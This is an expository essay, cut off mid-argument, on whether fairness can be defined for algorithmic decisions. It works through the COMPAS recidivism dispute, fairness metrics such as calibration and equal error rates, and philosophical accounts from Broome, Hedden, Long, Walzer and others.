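# Whether fairness can be given an agreed definition, and what follows for algorithmic decisions

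## The COMPAS dispute and the terms used to discuss fairness

Fairness is a standard for judging how benefits and burdens fall on different people, such as who gets a job or a loan and who waits for trial at home or in jail. Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts now leave part of these decisions to algorithms, programs that score a person by comparing their details with records of what other people later did. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study whether such scores are fair, in a field called algorithmic fairness, but they disagree about what the word means. De Raaij (2026) observes in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions in a decade without settling on one. Specialists in data privacy, by contrast, broadly accept a single formal definition of their own central idea, differential privacy.

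The field took its present shape from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that many US courts use to predict reoffending. The company Northpointe, now equivant, made it. In Broward County, Florida, defendants answer a long questionnaire, usually within a day of arriving in jail, and the software uses their answers and some official records to calculate a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The software does not use the defendant's race as an input. Judges in the county use the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

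In May 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. It opened with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in the street with a friend. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse break-in.

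Two cases prove little about a score that covers thousands of people, so the reporters also matched scores to later arrest records. The method is set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They treated a medium or high label as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
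|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white defendants. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, the software had labelled 805 (44.9%) medium or high risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). Among defendants who did have a new arrest, it had labelled 28.0% of the Black defendants low risk, compared with 47.7% of the white defendants.

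Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. It argued that a judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. The same table roughly supports this claim, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high label had a new arrest. In a passage that ProPublica quoted in its answer, the company described the uneven errors as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are spread differently. The company also alleged several technical mistakes, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still maintains that these led the reporters to a false conclusion of racial bias.

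*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right", and most commentators since the dispute have concluded the same. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict*, likewise holds that the two sides disagreed about how to measure bias, not about the data. That is mostly true, but the data contained a mistake that neither side noticed. ProPublica stopped collecting records on 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had correctly dropped the later-scored people who had not been arrested again but had kept 998 who had.

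Removing them leaves ProPublica's finding almost unchanged. The 44.9% and 23.5% stay the same because they cover only people with no new arrest, and the other two figures become 27.9% and 48.8%. Northpointe's figures change more. In the corrected data, 55% of the Black defendants with a medium or high label had a new arrest, compared with 49% of the white defendants with those labels. Both figures are lower than before and the gap between them is a little wider, so "the same risk" was an approximation.

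ProPublica also made a reasoning error. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out that a medium or high label multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants and by only 1.61 for Black defendants, and inferred that white defendants with such a label are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with one. ProPublica's own counts show the reverse (59% of white defendants against 63% of Black defendants), because white defendants start from lower odds. A regression gave ProPublica a better argument. Among people of the same age and sex, with similar criminal histories and the same later record of arrest or no arrest, Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score. Northpointe rejected the regression as badly specified. The argument continues ten years later, with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalyzing the Florida data using causal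 methods in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They concluded that models like COMPAS worsen a racial bias already present in the records.

### The measures

Each side relied on a fairness metric, a number that compares groups using a system's decisions and often later outcomes. These are usually protected groups, meaning groups defined by a trait, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Most metrics also need a measured outcome, which is the outcome recorded in the data. Here it is a new arrest within two years, but what matters is whether the person committed a crime, and the two may differ.

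The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. In ProPublica's data, it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Barenstein's correction lowered these figures to 43% and 30%.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. The equal error rates standard, also known as equalized odds, requires both rates to be the same in each group. COMPAS failed this standard in ProPublica's analysis.

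The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone who does not have the outcome, flagged or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone flagged. ProPublica made the same mistake in its answer to Northpointe, where it wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants "were misclassified". Dividing by everyone flagged would reverse the COMPAS finding. Of the defendants who were flagged, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were wrongly flagged, so by that measure white defendants would be the ones with a grievance.

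Dividing by everyone flagged is correct for a different metric, predictive parity, which requires that the share of flagged people who really have the outcome be the same in each group. Northpointe had something close to this in mind.

In a hypothetical example of the conflict, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a system flags some people in each group as likely to have a certain outcome.

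| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Missed | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

Predictive parity holds, and the system misses the same share of people with the outcome in both groups. Yet people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B. This can happen without anyone tampering with anything. A quarter of the flags are wrong in each group, but A has more flags, and so more wrong ones, because more of its members have the outcome. A also has fewer people without the outcome, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

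To lower A's false positive rate to 5%, the designers would have to cut its wrong flags from 100 to 25. If they kept all 300 correct flags, 92% of the flags in A would be right, compared with 75% in B, and predictive parity would no longer hold. Theorems from 2016 show how general this conflict is.

Calibration within groups is related to predictive parity but stricter. It applies to risk scores and requires that, in each group, a fraction *p* of the people given risk score *p* have the outcome. For example, about 15% of the people given a score of 15% should have the outcome, in both A and B. COMPAS scores are numbers from 1 to 10, not percentages, but Raghavan notes that an analyst can convert each score to a percentage by looking up what share of the people who received it had a new arrest.

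A system can pass the test of predictive parity but fail this one. The example passes predictive parity because flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have the outcome. If "not flagged" also counts as a score, the example fails this test, because 200 of the 600 unflagged people in A have the outcome (one in three), compared with 80 of the 840 in B (fewer than one in ten).

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires that a system select each group at the same rate, regardless of actual outcomes. The system in the example flags 40% of A and 16% of B, so it fails. A system can pass and still make many wrong decisions, as a small example of de Raaij's shows. Two groups of four applicants each include two qualified people. A system gives the benefit to the two qualified applicants in one group and the two unqualified applicants in the other. It selects half of each group,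 so it satisfies demographic parity, though every decision in the second group is wrong.

Regulators and auditors often express the same comparison as an impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. Computing it requires knowing which decision is favourable. If a flag means jail, the favourable decision is no flag, which 60% of A and 84% of B get, so A's impact ratio is 0.71. If the same predictions are used to offer places on a training course to those flagged, B loses out, with a ratio of 0.40.

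All these metrics compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand be treated similarly. In the usual formal version, someone first sets a distance between every two people, small for those who are alike in relevant ways, and the system's treatment of the two may differ by no more than that distance. As de Raaij says, the hard part is deciding which traits should count towards the distance, and how much. A system that treats everybody identically always meets the requirement but is useless for prediction.

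Validity is separate from all of these. It means that a system predicts or measures what it is said to. In ProPublica's data, the low-risk and higher-risk labels were correct for about 65% of defendants. Of those labelled medium or high risk for *violent* crime, 20% were arrested for a violent crime within two years. A score could be this weak, or weaker, for every group equally, and a comparison between groups would then show no difference.

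### Worse than others, or worse than one is owed

Borden could have objected to her score of 8 on two different grounds. One is that Prater got a 3 despite a far worse record. The other is that a few juvenile misdemeanours don't justify labelling anyone high risk, whatever score anyone else received.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew this distinction in 1974, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. What a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes does not. A comparative complaint has the form "I was treated worse than others", and a non-comparative one has the form "I was treated worse than I am owed". US constitutional law handles the two largely under separate clauses, equal protection for comparative complaints and due process for non-comparative ones. Some philosophers would keep the word "fairness" for comparative complaints and use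 "justice" for the rest. That usage is reasonable, but people who protest that a decision was unfair seldom follow it.

ProPublica's headline finding and Northpointe's defence both compared racial groups. The law professor Danielle Citron, asked by ProPublica for her view, said in part that the whole point of due process is accuracy, and that a system wrong 40% of the time falls short of it. That objection would hold even if the errors fell evenly on every race. Narayanan (2026) takes the point further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, arguing that even if the reporters had found no racial disparity, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for what a formula predicts they will do.

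The two kinds of complaint can also conflict. In the example, a designer could equalise the false positive rates by raising B's from 5% to 20%, which would wrongly flag another 120 people in B. People in A would no longer have a comparative complaint, but none of them would be better off, and those 120 people in B would have a new non-comparative complaint. Most people would not regard this as progress, which suggests that they care about more than how the two groups compare.

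### One concept, several conceptions

The two sides in 2016 shared a concept of fairness but disagreed about what it requires. Philosophers distinguish a concept, the idea people share when they argue, from rival conceptions of it, which are fuller accounts of what the idea requires. For example, two people can both want a fair wage and disagree about how to work one out. Their disagreement is real because they share the concept. If "fair" had two unrelated meanings, as "bank" does, they could stop arguing once they noticed.

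The obvious candidate for a shared concept of comparative fairness is the maxim that one should treat like cases alike. The maxim does not specify which likeness counts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how both parties to the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. If it means that two people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, it leads to something close to equal error rates. If it means that two people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, it leads to predictive parity.

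It may not even capture everything people mean by comparative fairness. Airports screen every passenger's bag, though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people think this is fair because it treats unlike cases alike. How much the shared concept contains is therefore uncertain, and the less it contains, the more room there is for conflicting conceptions.

Views on whether fairness can be given an agreed definition fall into roughly five groups. Some people hold that one definition is correct and that its rivals measure something other than fairness. Others think the correct definition depends on the setting, so the right one for bail may not suit lending. A third, more pessimistic group thinks the concept itself is open to dispute, and that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about what fairness means however long they argue. A fourth group would leave the definition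 open and seek agreement on a procedure, such as who gets to choose the standard and how a person can challenge the result. Others, including Narayanan, think the search for a definition is a mistake, because the harm lies mostly in the institutions that use the algorithms and can't be measured with any fairness metric.

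## The view that one definition is correct

Some philosophers think fairness has one correct definition, and that at least one side in the 2016 COMPAS dispute was measuring something else. This is plausible, since part of that dispute was plain error, such as ProPublica's misreading of its own odds. A question can also have a correct answer even when people disagree about it. Intelligent people get simple probability puzzles wrong and defend the wrong answer for hours. To make the view convincing, though, its defenders need a definition that gives the right verdict in case after case, and an explanation of why so many sensible people prefer a wrong one.

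### Fairness as the satisfaction of claims

The philosopher John Broome proposed the best-known candidate for a general definition in his 1990 article "Fairness". Some reasons to give a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. His examples, as listed in Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), include needs and debts of gratitude. A hospital might also want to give a kidney to a celebrity for the publicity, but that reason is not a claim, because it isn't a duty owed to the celebrity. On this theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

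Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the theory with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong, and he should repay the same proportion of each debt, which gives Abram 10 and Benvolio 30. In another case, two people worked on a joint project now worth 20, one for a day a week and the other for three. Their claims differ in strength, so the fair division is 5 and 15.

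A kidney can't be divided like this. If two patients have equal claims to it, one claim goes wholly unmet. A doctor could treat them equally by throwing the kidney away, but that would be absurd. Broome proposes a lottery, because an equal chance of getting the kidney is a "surrogate" that satisfies each claim to some extent. This explains why a lottery seems fairer than letting the doctor pick, even though only one patient gets the kidney either way. If one patient's claim is stronger, that patient should get a proportionally larger chance, as Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. Critics have objected that the right chances are almost impossible to work out.

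Broome also separates what is fair from what is right. In *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998), he considers a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. This distinction helps the case for a single definition because it explains away some disagreements. People who call it "fair" to save the five may have correctly seen that it is right but used the wrong word.

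But the theory has some odd results. *Treating Broome Fairly* (Piller, 2017) quotes Broome as accepting that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same, even if that is nothing. By this reasoning Romeo could pay his creditors 5 and 15, keep the other 20 and still be fair. Wintein and Heilmann reply that fairness also has an absolute side, which requires him to pay as much of what he owes as he can. Broome can say that Romeo wrongs his creditors without being unfair to either of them. The dispute is largely about whether "fairness" should cover non-comparative complaints as well as comparative ones. Philosophers who share Broome's starting point also disagree about lotteries. *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby, 2014) argues that the fairness of a lottery should count only once the outcome is as fair as it can be.

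More seriously, Broome never gives a general theory of what creates a claim. Defendants waiting in jail may all accept that judges should satisfy claims in proportion to their strength and still not know who has a claim to release. The philosopher Sune Holm has tried to apply the theory to algorithms. As Castro describes it, Holm reads both sides of the COMPAS dispute as drawing on Broome's principle. Equal error rates, for example, would give people with the same claim, such as defendants who would not reoffend, the same chance of release whatever their race. Holm concludes that Broome's theory favours equal error rates.

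Castro finds a mistake in this. In the two-group example, the system flags 20% of the people in group A who do not have the outcome. It doesn't follow that each of them had a 20% chance of being flagged. A program usually gives the same result for the same inputs, so each person's chance was in effect either 0% or 100%. Castro would instead ask whether the result would have been different if the person's race had been different, a test computer scientists call counterfactual fairness. A similar test for whether a kidney lottery was rigged is to ask whether a loser would have won if he had been friends with the hospital's staff.

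### A fair predictor that fails ten tests

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from the statistics instead. He collected eleven criteria that researchers had proposed as requirements of fairness, and looked for a predictor that was obviously fair but violated them. One such predictor is enough to rule out the criteria it violates, because a fair predictor must meet every genuine requirement of fairness. He considered whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to, and left aside the decisions people base on those predictions.

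In his example, everyone is given a weighted coin at random, labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. People are then assigned at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

Suppose that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest. In Room 1, twelve people have coins with a 75% chance of heads, and nine of those coins land heads. Eight people have coins with a 12.5% chance, and one lands heads. In Room 2, ten people have 60% coins, of which six land heads, and ten have 40% coins, of which four do. The base rate is the same in both rooms, at ten heads out of twenty, yet the rooms differ on everything else that the criteria compare:

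| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
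| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The predictor therefore violates ten of the eleven criteria, including equal error rates, predictive parity and demographic parity. It does so because Room 1 happens to contain clear cases and Room 2 borderline ones, on which the predictor makes more mistakes. Nobody in Room 2 has been treated worse because of their room. If the organisers gave prizes for some predictions, people in one room might do better than people in the other, but still not because of the room.

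This is a strong argument against treating any of the ten criteria as a strict requirement. It also weakens the conclusion that unequal base rates make unfairness unavoidable, because the criteria fail here even though the base rates are equal. Many people have drawn that conclusion from the impossibility theorems, which show that several of the criteria conflict when base rates differ. Hedden allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, which is how the law professor Deborah Hellman regards unequal ratios of the two error rates.

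The eleventh criterion, calibration within groups, holds in both rooms. But a predictor that reports each coin's exact chance of heads can't violate it, so the example doesn't support it and Hedden has to argue for it separately. He says that if a score of 70% went with a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in another, the same score would be different evidence depending on who received it. That seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Calibration is plainly not enough for fairness, and Hedden doesn't claim that it is. In the two-group example, a designer could give everyone in A a score of 50% and everyone in B a score of 20%. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated, even though they would be based only on group membership.

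### Why unequal false positive rates seem unfair

If calibration is the right criterion, its defenders still have to explain why many people felt that ProPublica had found something unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, gives the fullest explanation. Part of it is that a phrase like "equal rates of people wrongly flagged" could describe either calibration or equal false positive rates.

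His main example is a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In each section, 80% of the Bs she gives are deserved. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in Section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, a Section 2 student who deserved an A, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade and wishes he had been in Section 1.

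Long thinks Filbert can complain about the wrong grade but not about his section. The teacher would have marked his paper the same way in either section, so he has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. Long argues that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody in it has a complaint of unfairness based on the difference between the groups. If the teacher had marked Section 1 more harshly, so that only 75% of its Bs were deserved, Filbert would have had reason to prefer Section 2, even though Section 2 would still have had the higher false positive rate.

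Long also gives the example of an agency that uses COMPAS to pay a cash benefit to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, but a false positive would now mean getting money. To equalise the rates, the agency would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, turning some of them away while paying white defendants who were no more at risk. It is hard to see how fairness could be a reason to do that.

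He suggests that people carry over an intuition from a different kind of case. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to come, but have to leave out 30 of them. A fair lottery, which Broome's theory also recommends, gives everyone the same one-in-five chance of being left out. Equal false positive rates resemble this lottery. But a judge doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble, and so can't share out the risk of a mistake among them.

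In Long's view, the judge can set a threshold that reflects how bad it is to jail someone needlessly and how bad it is to release someone who reoffends. Once that threshold is right, fairness requires calibration. If a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for Black defendants, and a judge jails everyone with an 8, Black defendants with that score run twice the risk of being jailed needlessly (40% against 20%), just as they would if the judge openly held them to a stricter standard.

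The false positive rates in Filbert's case can differ only because the A papers in Section 2 are, on average, easier to mistake for B papers. Filbert would gain nothing by moving his own paper to Section 1, but someone who cares about the A students in Section 2 may want to know why their work is easier to misjudge, particularly if the "sections" are races and the "papers" are arrest records.

### Two rivals to calibration

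In 2023 a philosopher took up this concern and defended equal error rates against the coin case by changing what counts as an error. Under this definition, whether a person is qualified depends on what they are disposed to do at the time of the decision, whatever happens afterwards. Someone with a 75% coin is more likely than not to get heads, even if the next toss comes up tails. The coin predictor therefore makes no mistakes in either room, and its error rates are equal, at zero. Procedural fairness would then require that qualified people in every group be equally likely to be misjudged. People from marginalised groups are often more likely to be misjudged, because poverty and a lack of legal work make a law-abiding person look risky on paper.

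This seems a good reply to the coin argument, and it captures something that calibration misses. But nobody can observe such dispositions directly, so ProPublica's counts of later arrests don't show how many defendants COMPAS misclassified in this sense. The reformulation's author accepts that people can't always tell whether a procedure is fair. The revised standard also still conflicts with calibration in most cases where base rates differ, so at least one of the two isn't a requirement of fairness.

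The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another candidate, base rate tracking, in 2022. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. In the two-group example, A's average score should be 30 percentage points higher than B's. The idea is that a difference in treatment needs a matching difference in the facts. Eva's criterion wasn't among Hedden's eleven, and the coin case is not a counterexample to it, since the average score is 50% in both rooms. Any predictor calibrated within groups satisfies it, because the average score in each group then equals that group's base rate.

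The reverse isn't true, and Eva uses an example about drivers to argue that calibration is too strict a requirement. A program scores drivers by credit record alone, giving a 5% risk to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. Young drivers have a 3.75% risk regardless of credit, while old drivers have a 2.5% risk with good credit and 5% with bad. A score of 5% therefore corresponds to a different risk for young and old drivers, so calibration within age groups fails. Relative to young drivers, old drivers with good credit get scores that are too high, and old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low. But both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%, and Eva concludes that the program is fair to both.

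Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, doubts that many people would agree. The old driver with good credit gets little comfort from learning that other old drivers benefit from the opposite mistake. The program also divides young drivers by a trait that predicts nothing about them. The objection seems right and can be taken further, since a program that assigned scores at random within each group would satisfy base rate tracking if the averages were right. Base rate tracking also requires scores to differ wherever base rates do, a requirement the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions with the example of airport screening.

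### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Hu's main target is the argument for calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. She points out that real people belong to many groups at once. In her example, eight equally large groups, formed by combining race, age and sex, all receive a score of 8:

| | Men with the outcome | Women with the outcome |
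|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and age, since 80% of the people who receive an 8 in each racial and age group have the outcome. It is not calibrated by sex, since 92.5% of the men who receive an 8 have the outcome but only 67.5% of the women do. Emily, a white woman aged 20, received an 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% using the rate for white people, 67.5% using the rate for women, and 70% using the rate for white women aged 20. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates do not determine which one to use. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because for any other predictor one could define a group of the people it gets wrong.

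Finding the right group for each person would not help either. Hu observes that anyone who could do that could look up Emily's risk directly and would no longer need the assurance that calibration is supposed to provide. She thinks base rate tracking has the same problem, because it too relies on group averages to show how a program should treat individuals.

Defenders of calibration can partly answer this objection. Designers can calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once, a technique called multicalibration, although some groups will always be left out. Defenders can also point out that Hedden said only that fairness might require calibration, not that calibration guarantees fairness. A score that overstates the risk of Black defendants still looks objectionable, whatever other groups they belong to. But Hedden then has to say which groups matter, because if every group does,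 no imperfect predictor is fair. If only some groups matter, such as races and sexes, something other than calibration has to explain why, probably the history of how people in those groups have been treated.

The coins avoid this problem because each has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads, so nothing else about its owner matters. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, which objects that people differ from coins in this respect. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can rerun a defendant's life, so a machine-learning system predicts what the defendant will do from what other people did. Hertweck and her co-authors accept that the coin argument is correct but deny that it shows much about such systems, for which the criteria that failed in the coin case might still be requirements.

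Hedden anticipated part of this objection. He grants that races, unlike rooms, are partly social creations with a history of oppression, and that they influence people's lives. He offers a second version of the case that replaces the coins with real people's behaviour, such as loan defaults, and in which the organisers again send people to the rooms at random. The predictor can still fail the same ten criteria, although nobody suffers because of their room. But this version assumes that each score matches that individual's true probability, and Hertweck says a system trained on other people's data can't provide such scores. The coin argument does establish that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves. Anyone who thinks they are unfair between races has to explain what about race makes them so.

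### Hiring without calibration

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, tests calibration on an ordinary hiring committee. Five hundred men and five hundred women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. The committee pays no attention to sex, and it correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. So about 84% of the approved men are qualified, compared with 27% of the approved women.

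"Approved" therefore means very different things for men and women, although the error rates are equal. Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. The same test would show no bias in this committee, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that there is none. If the committee gave every man a few extra points, an approved man might still be more likely to be qualified than an approved woman. Someone who strictly requires calibration would have to say that men still had a complaint, which is hard to accept. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no good reason to demand calibration of a court's software when people don't demand it of a committee.

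Hedden could reply that "approved" is a yes-or-no verdict, and that equal reliability of such verdicts is predictive parity, one of the ten criteria he rejects. But the problem returns if the committee has to put a probability on each approval and has no other information. To be calibrated, it must give a man 84% and a woman with the same application 27%, so it has to give her a lower score because she is a woman. Hedden discusses a similar case in a footnote, where the coins have no labels and a predictor can be calibrated only by using people's room numbers. He says this may be a true dilemma, but if he must give up either calibration or blindness to groups, he is inclined to give up blindness. He could add that the committee is free to set different thresholds for men and women when it decides whom to hire. That is consistent, but it means that most of what people care about in hiring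 depends on the decision rather than the prediction.

Lippert-Rasmussen also reverses Filbert's case. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected has no reason to wish he were a woman, since he would have had the same 10% chance of being accepted. So by Long's own reasoning, the lack of calibration gives him no complaint. This seems correct, and it suggests that the argument never favoured calibration in particular. If a procedure ignores group membership, changing only a person's group would not change how it treats them, whichever statistics are unequal. The argument instead supports something like Castro's counterfactual test. Lippert-Rasmussen is less confident about what should replace calibration, and tentatively suggests that a lack of calibration is unfair unless it results from different base rates.

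### When the defenders disagree

The people who think there is one correct definition have ended up with several. This doesn't refute them, because their view already implies that when two definitions conflict, at least one is wrong. But the disagreement makes it harder for any of them to be confident. Most of them invent a simple case, judge whether it is fair, and see which criteria fail. If that method were reliable, we would expect careful people who use it to converge. Yet Eva judges the program in the drivers case to be fair, while Hu judges it unfair from the same numbers.

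These writers may disagree less than they seem to. Hu notes that they mean different things by "fairness": Eva means fairness to groups, Hedden means fairness to individuals in view of their group, and Long means fair procedure. All three could be right about the kind they mean, but then each would have found the standard for only one kind of fairness, when they set out to find the standard for fairness in general.

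Even if calibration were accepted as necessary for fairness, it would be only one requirement, and a judge with a perfectly calibrated score would still have to decide how high a risk justifies jail. Broome's theory comes closer to a definition, since it describes what fairness is and applies to allocating kidneys and repaying debts as well as to risk scores. It also leaves the most undecided, because anyone applying it has to work out what people are owed, and whatever gives a defendant a claim to release is unlikely to be what gives an applicant a claim to a loan.

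## The view that different settings call for different definitions

Parents usually give more help to the child who needs it more, employers pay more to the worker who does more, and democracies give every adult one vote. These rules differ, but few people conclude that only one of them can be fair. Pluralists about fairness think similarly that each definition in the COMPAS dispute may be correct in some settings, but that none is correct in all.

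### Reasons for giving people things

The political philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known case for pluralism in his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*. He argued that people in a society share an understanding of what each good is for, and that this understanding determines how they should distribute it. If they think of medicine as care for the sick, they should distribute it according to illness rather than wealth. Walzer worried less about unequal wealth than about what wealth could buy. He wanted to stop success in one sphere from carrying over into others, as it does when rich people can buy public office.

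By this standard, an employer who screens applicants by credit score may be acting unfairly even if the score does well on the usual metrics, such as calibration and equal error rates across groups, because trouble in one sphere (debt) would still cause trouble in another (work).

David Miller, in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), starts from relationships instead of goods. In a family or a close community, people should share according to need. Where people cooperate for some practical purpose, as in a workplace, rewards should match contributions, which Miller treats as a matter of desert. Citizens should have equal rights. The same people can have more than one of these relationships. Two sisters who own a bakery might divide the profits by hours worked, look after each other in illness without counting the hours, and each have one vote in elections.

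Some disagreements about fairness disappear once people name the setting. Someone who says that fairness means equality may be thinking of votes, while someone who says it means getting what you deserve may be thinking of wages. The defenders of a single definition relied on different cases, including a kidney lottery, a teacher marking papers and a hiring committee. Each may have been right about their own case but wrong to generalise from it.

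Walzer and Miller describe the right reason for giving someone a good, such as need or desert, but they don't tell a bank which fairness metric to use. A program that predicts who meets such a criterion will make mistakes, and the metrics concern how those mistakes are distributed across groups. Researchers have tried to choose a metric for each setting by considering the harm a mistake does, what justifies treating people differently, and how the data were produced.

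### What a mistake costs

A false positive can put someone in jail or get them a service they didn't need, depending on how the high score is used. The law professor Sandra Mayson argued in 2019 that courts should respond to high risk with support instead of restraint where possible, partly because a high score would then be less of a burden. Long's example of an agency that pays cash to people with high COMPAS scores relied on the same point.

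Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is defaulting on a debt. A bank might refuse loans to everyone the system flags, or a charity might use the same flags to offer free debt advice.

| | Loan refusal | Offer of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses from a mistake | People refused who would have repaid | People not offered advice who will default |
| Group A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
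| Group B | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The bank wrongly flags reliable people in A at four times the rate it wrongly flags reliable people in B. The charity misses the same share of people in need in both groups. So the same flags look unfair at the bank and fair at the charity, and people who disagree about whether the algorithm is fair could both be right if they had different uses in mind.

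This is a real gain, but it depends on correctly judging the harm each kind of error does. The bank's false negatives can hurt borrowers too, since someone who gets a loan and then defaults may lose a home. An offer of help can also be unwelcome, for example if a family that accepts it is then investigated. And if advice is scarce, the charity's false positives harm people who miss out, because 140 of its 560 offers go to people who would have managed anyway, while 280 people in need get none.

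Even with the costs settled, people can compare the groups in more than one way. Of the people who get no offer, one in three in group A will default, compared with fewer than one in ten in group B. Someone from group A could reasonably say that the charity stopped making offers too early in their group.

### What justifies a difference

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) ask when unequal calibration wrongs someone. They count a practice as unfair if it is wrongful discrimination in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense. Roughly, this means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, either out of prejudice or in a way that leaves the group worse off when many people do it.

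In the first case, Ann and Bob choose films using scores that they treat as their chances of enjoying each one. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. A film they have a probability *p* of liking is therefore worth 2*p* − 1 on average, and they should watch it if *p* is above 50%. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. Bob follows the same rule as Ann, but he watches some films he was likely to dislike and misses others he would probably have enjoyed. If the service treats all men like this, men do worse than women because they are men.

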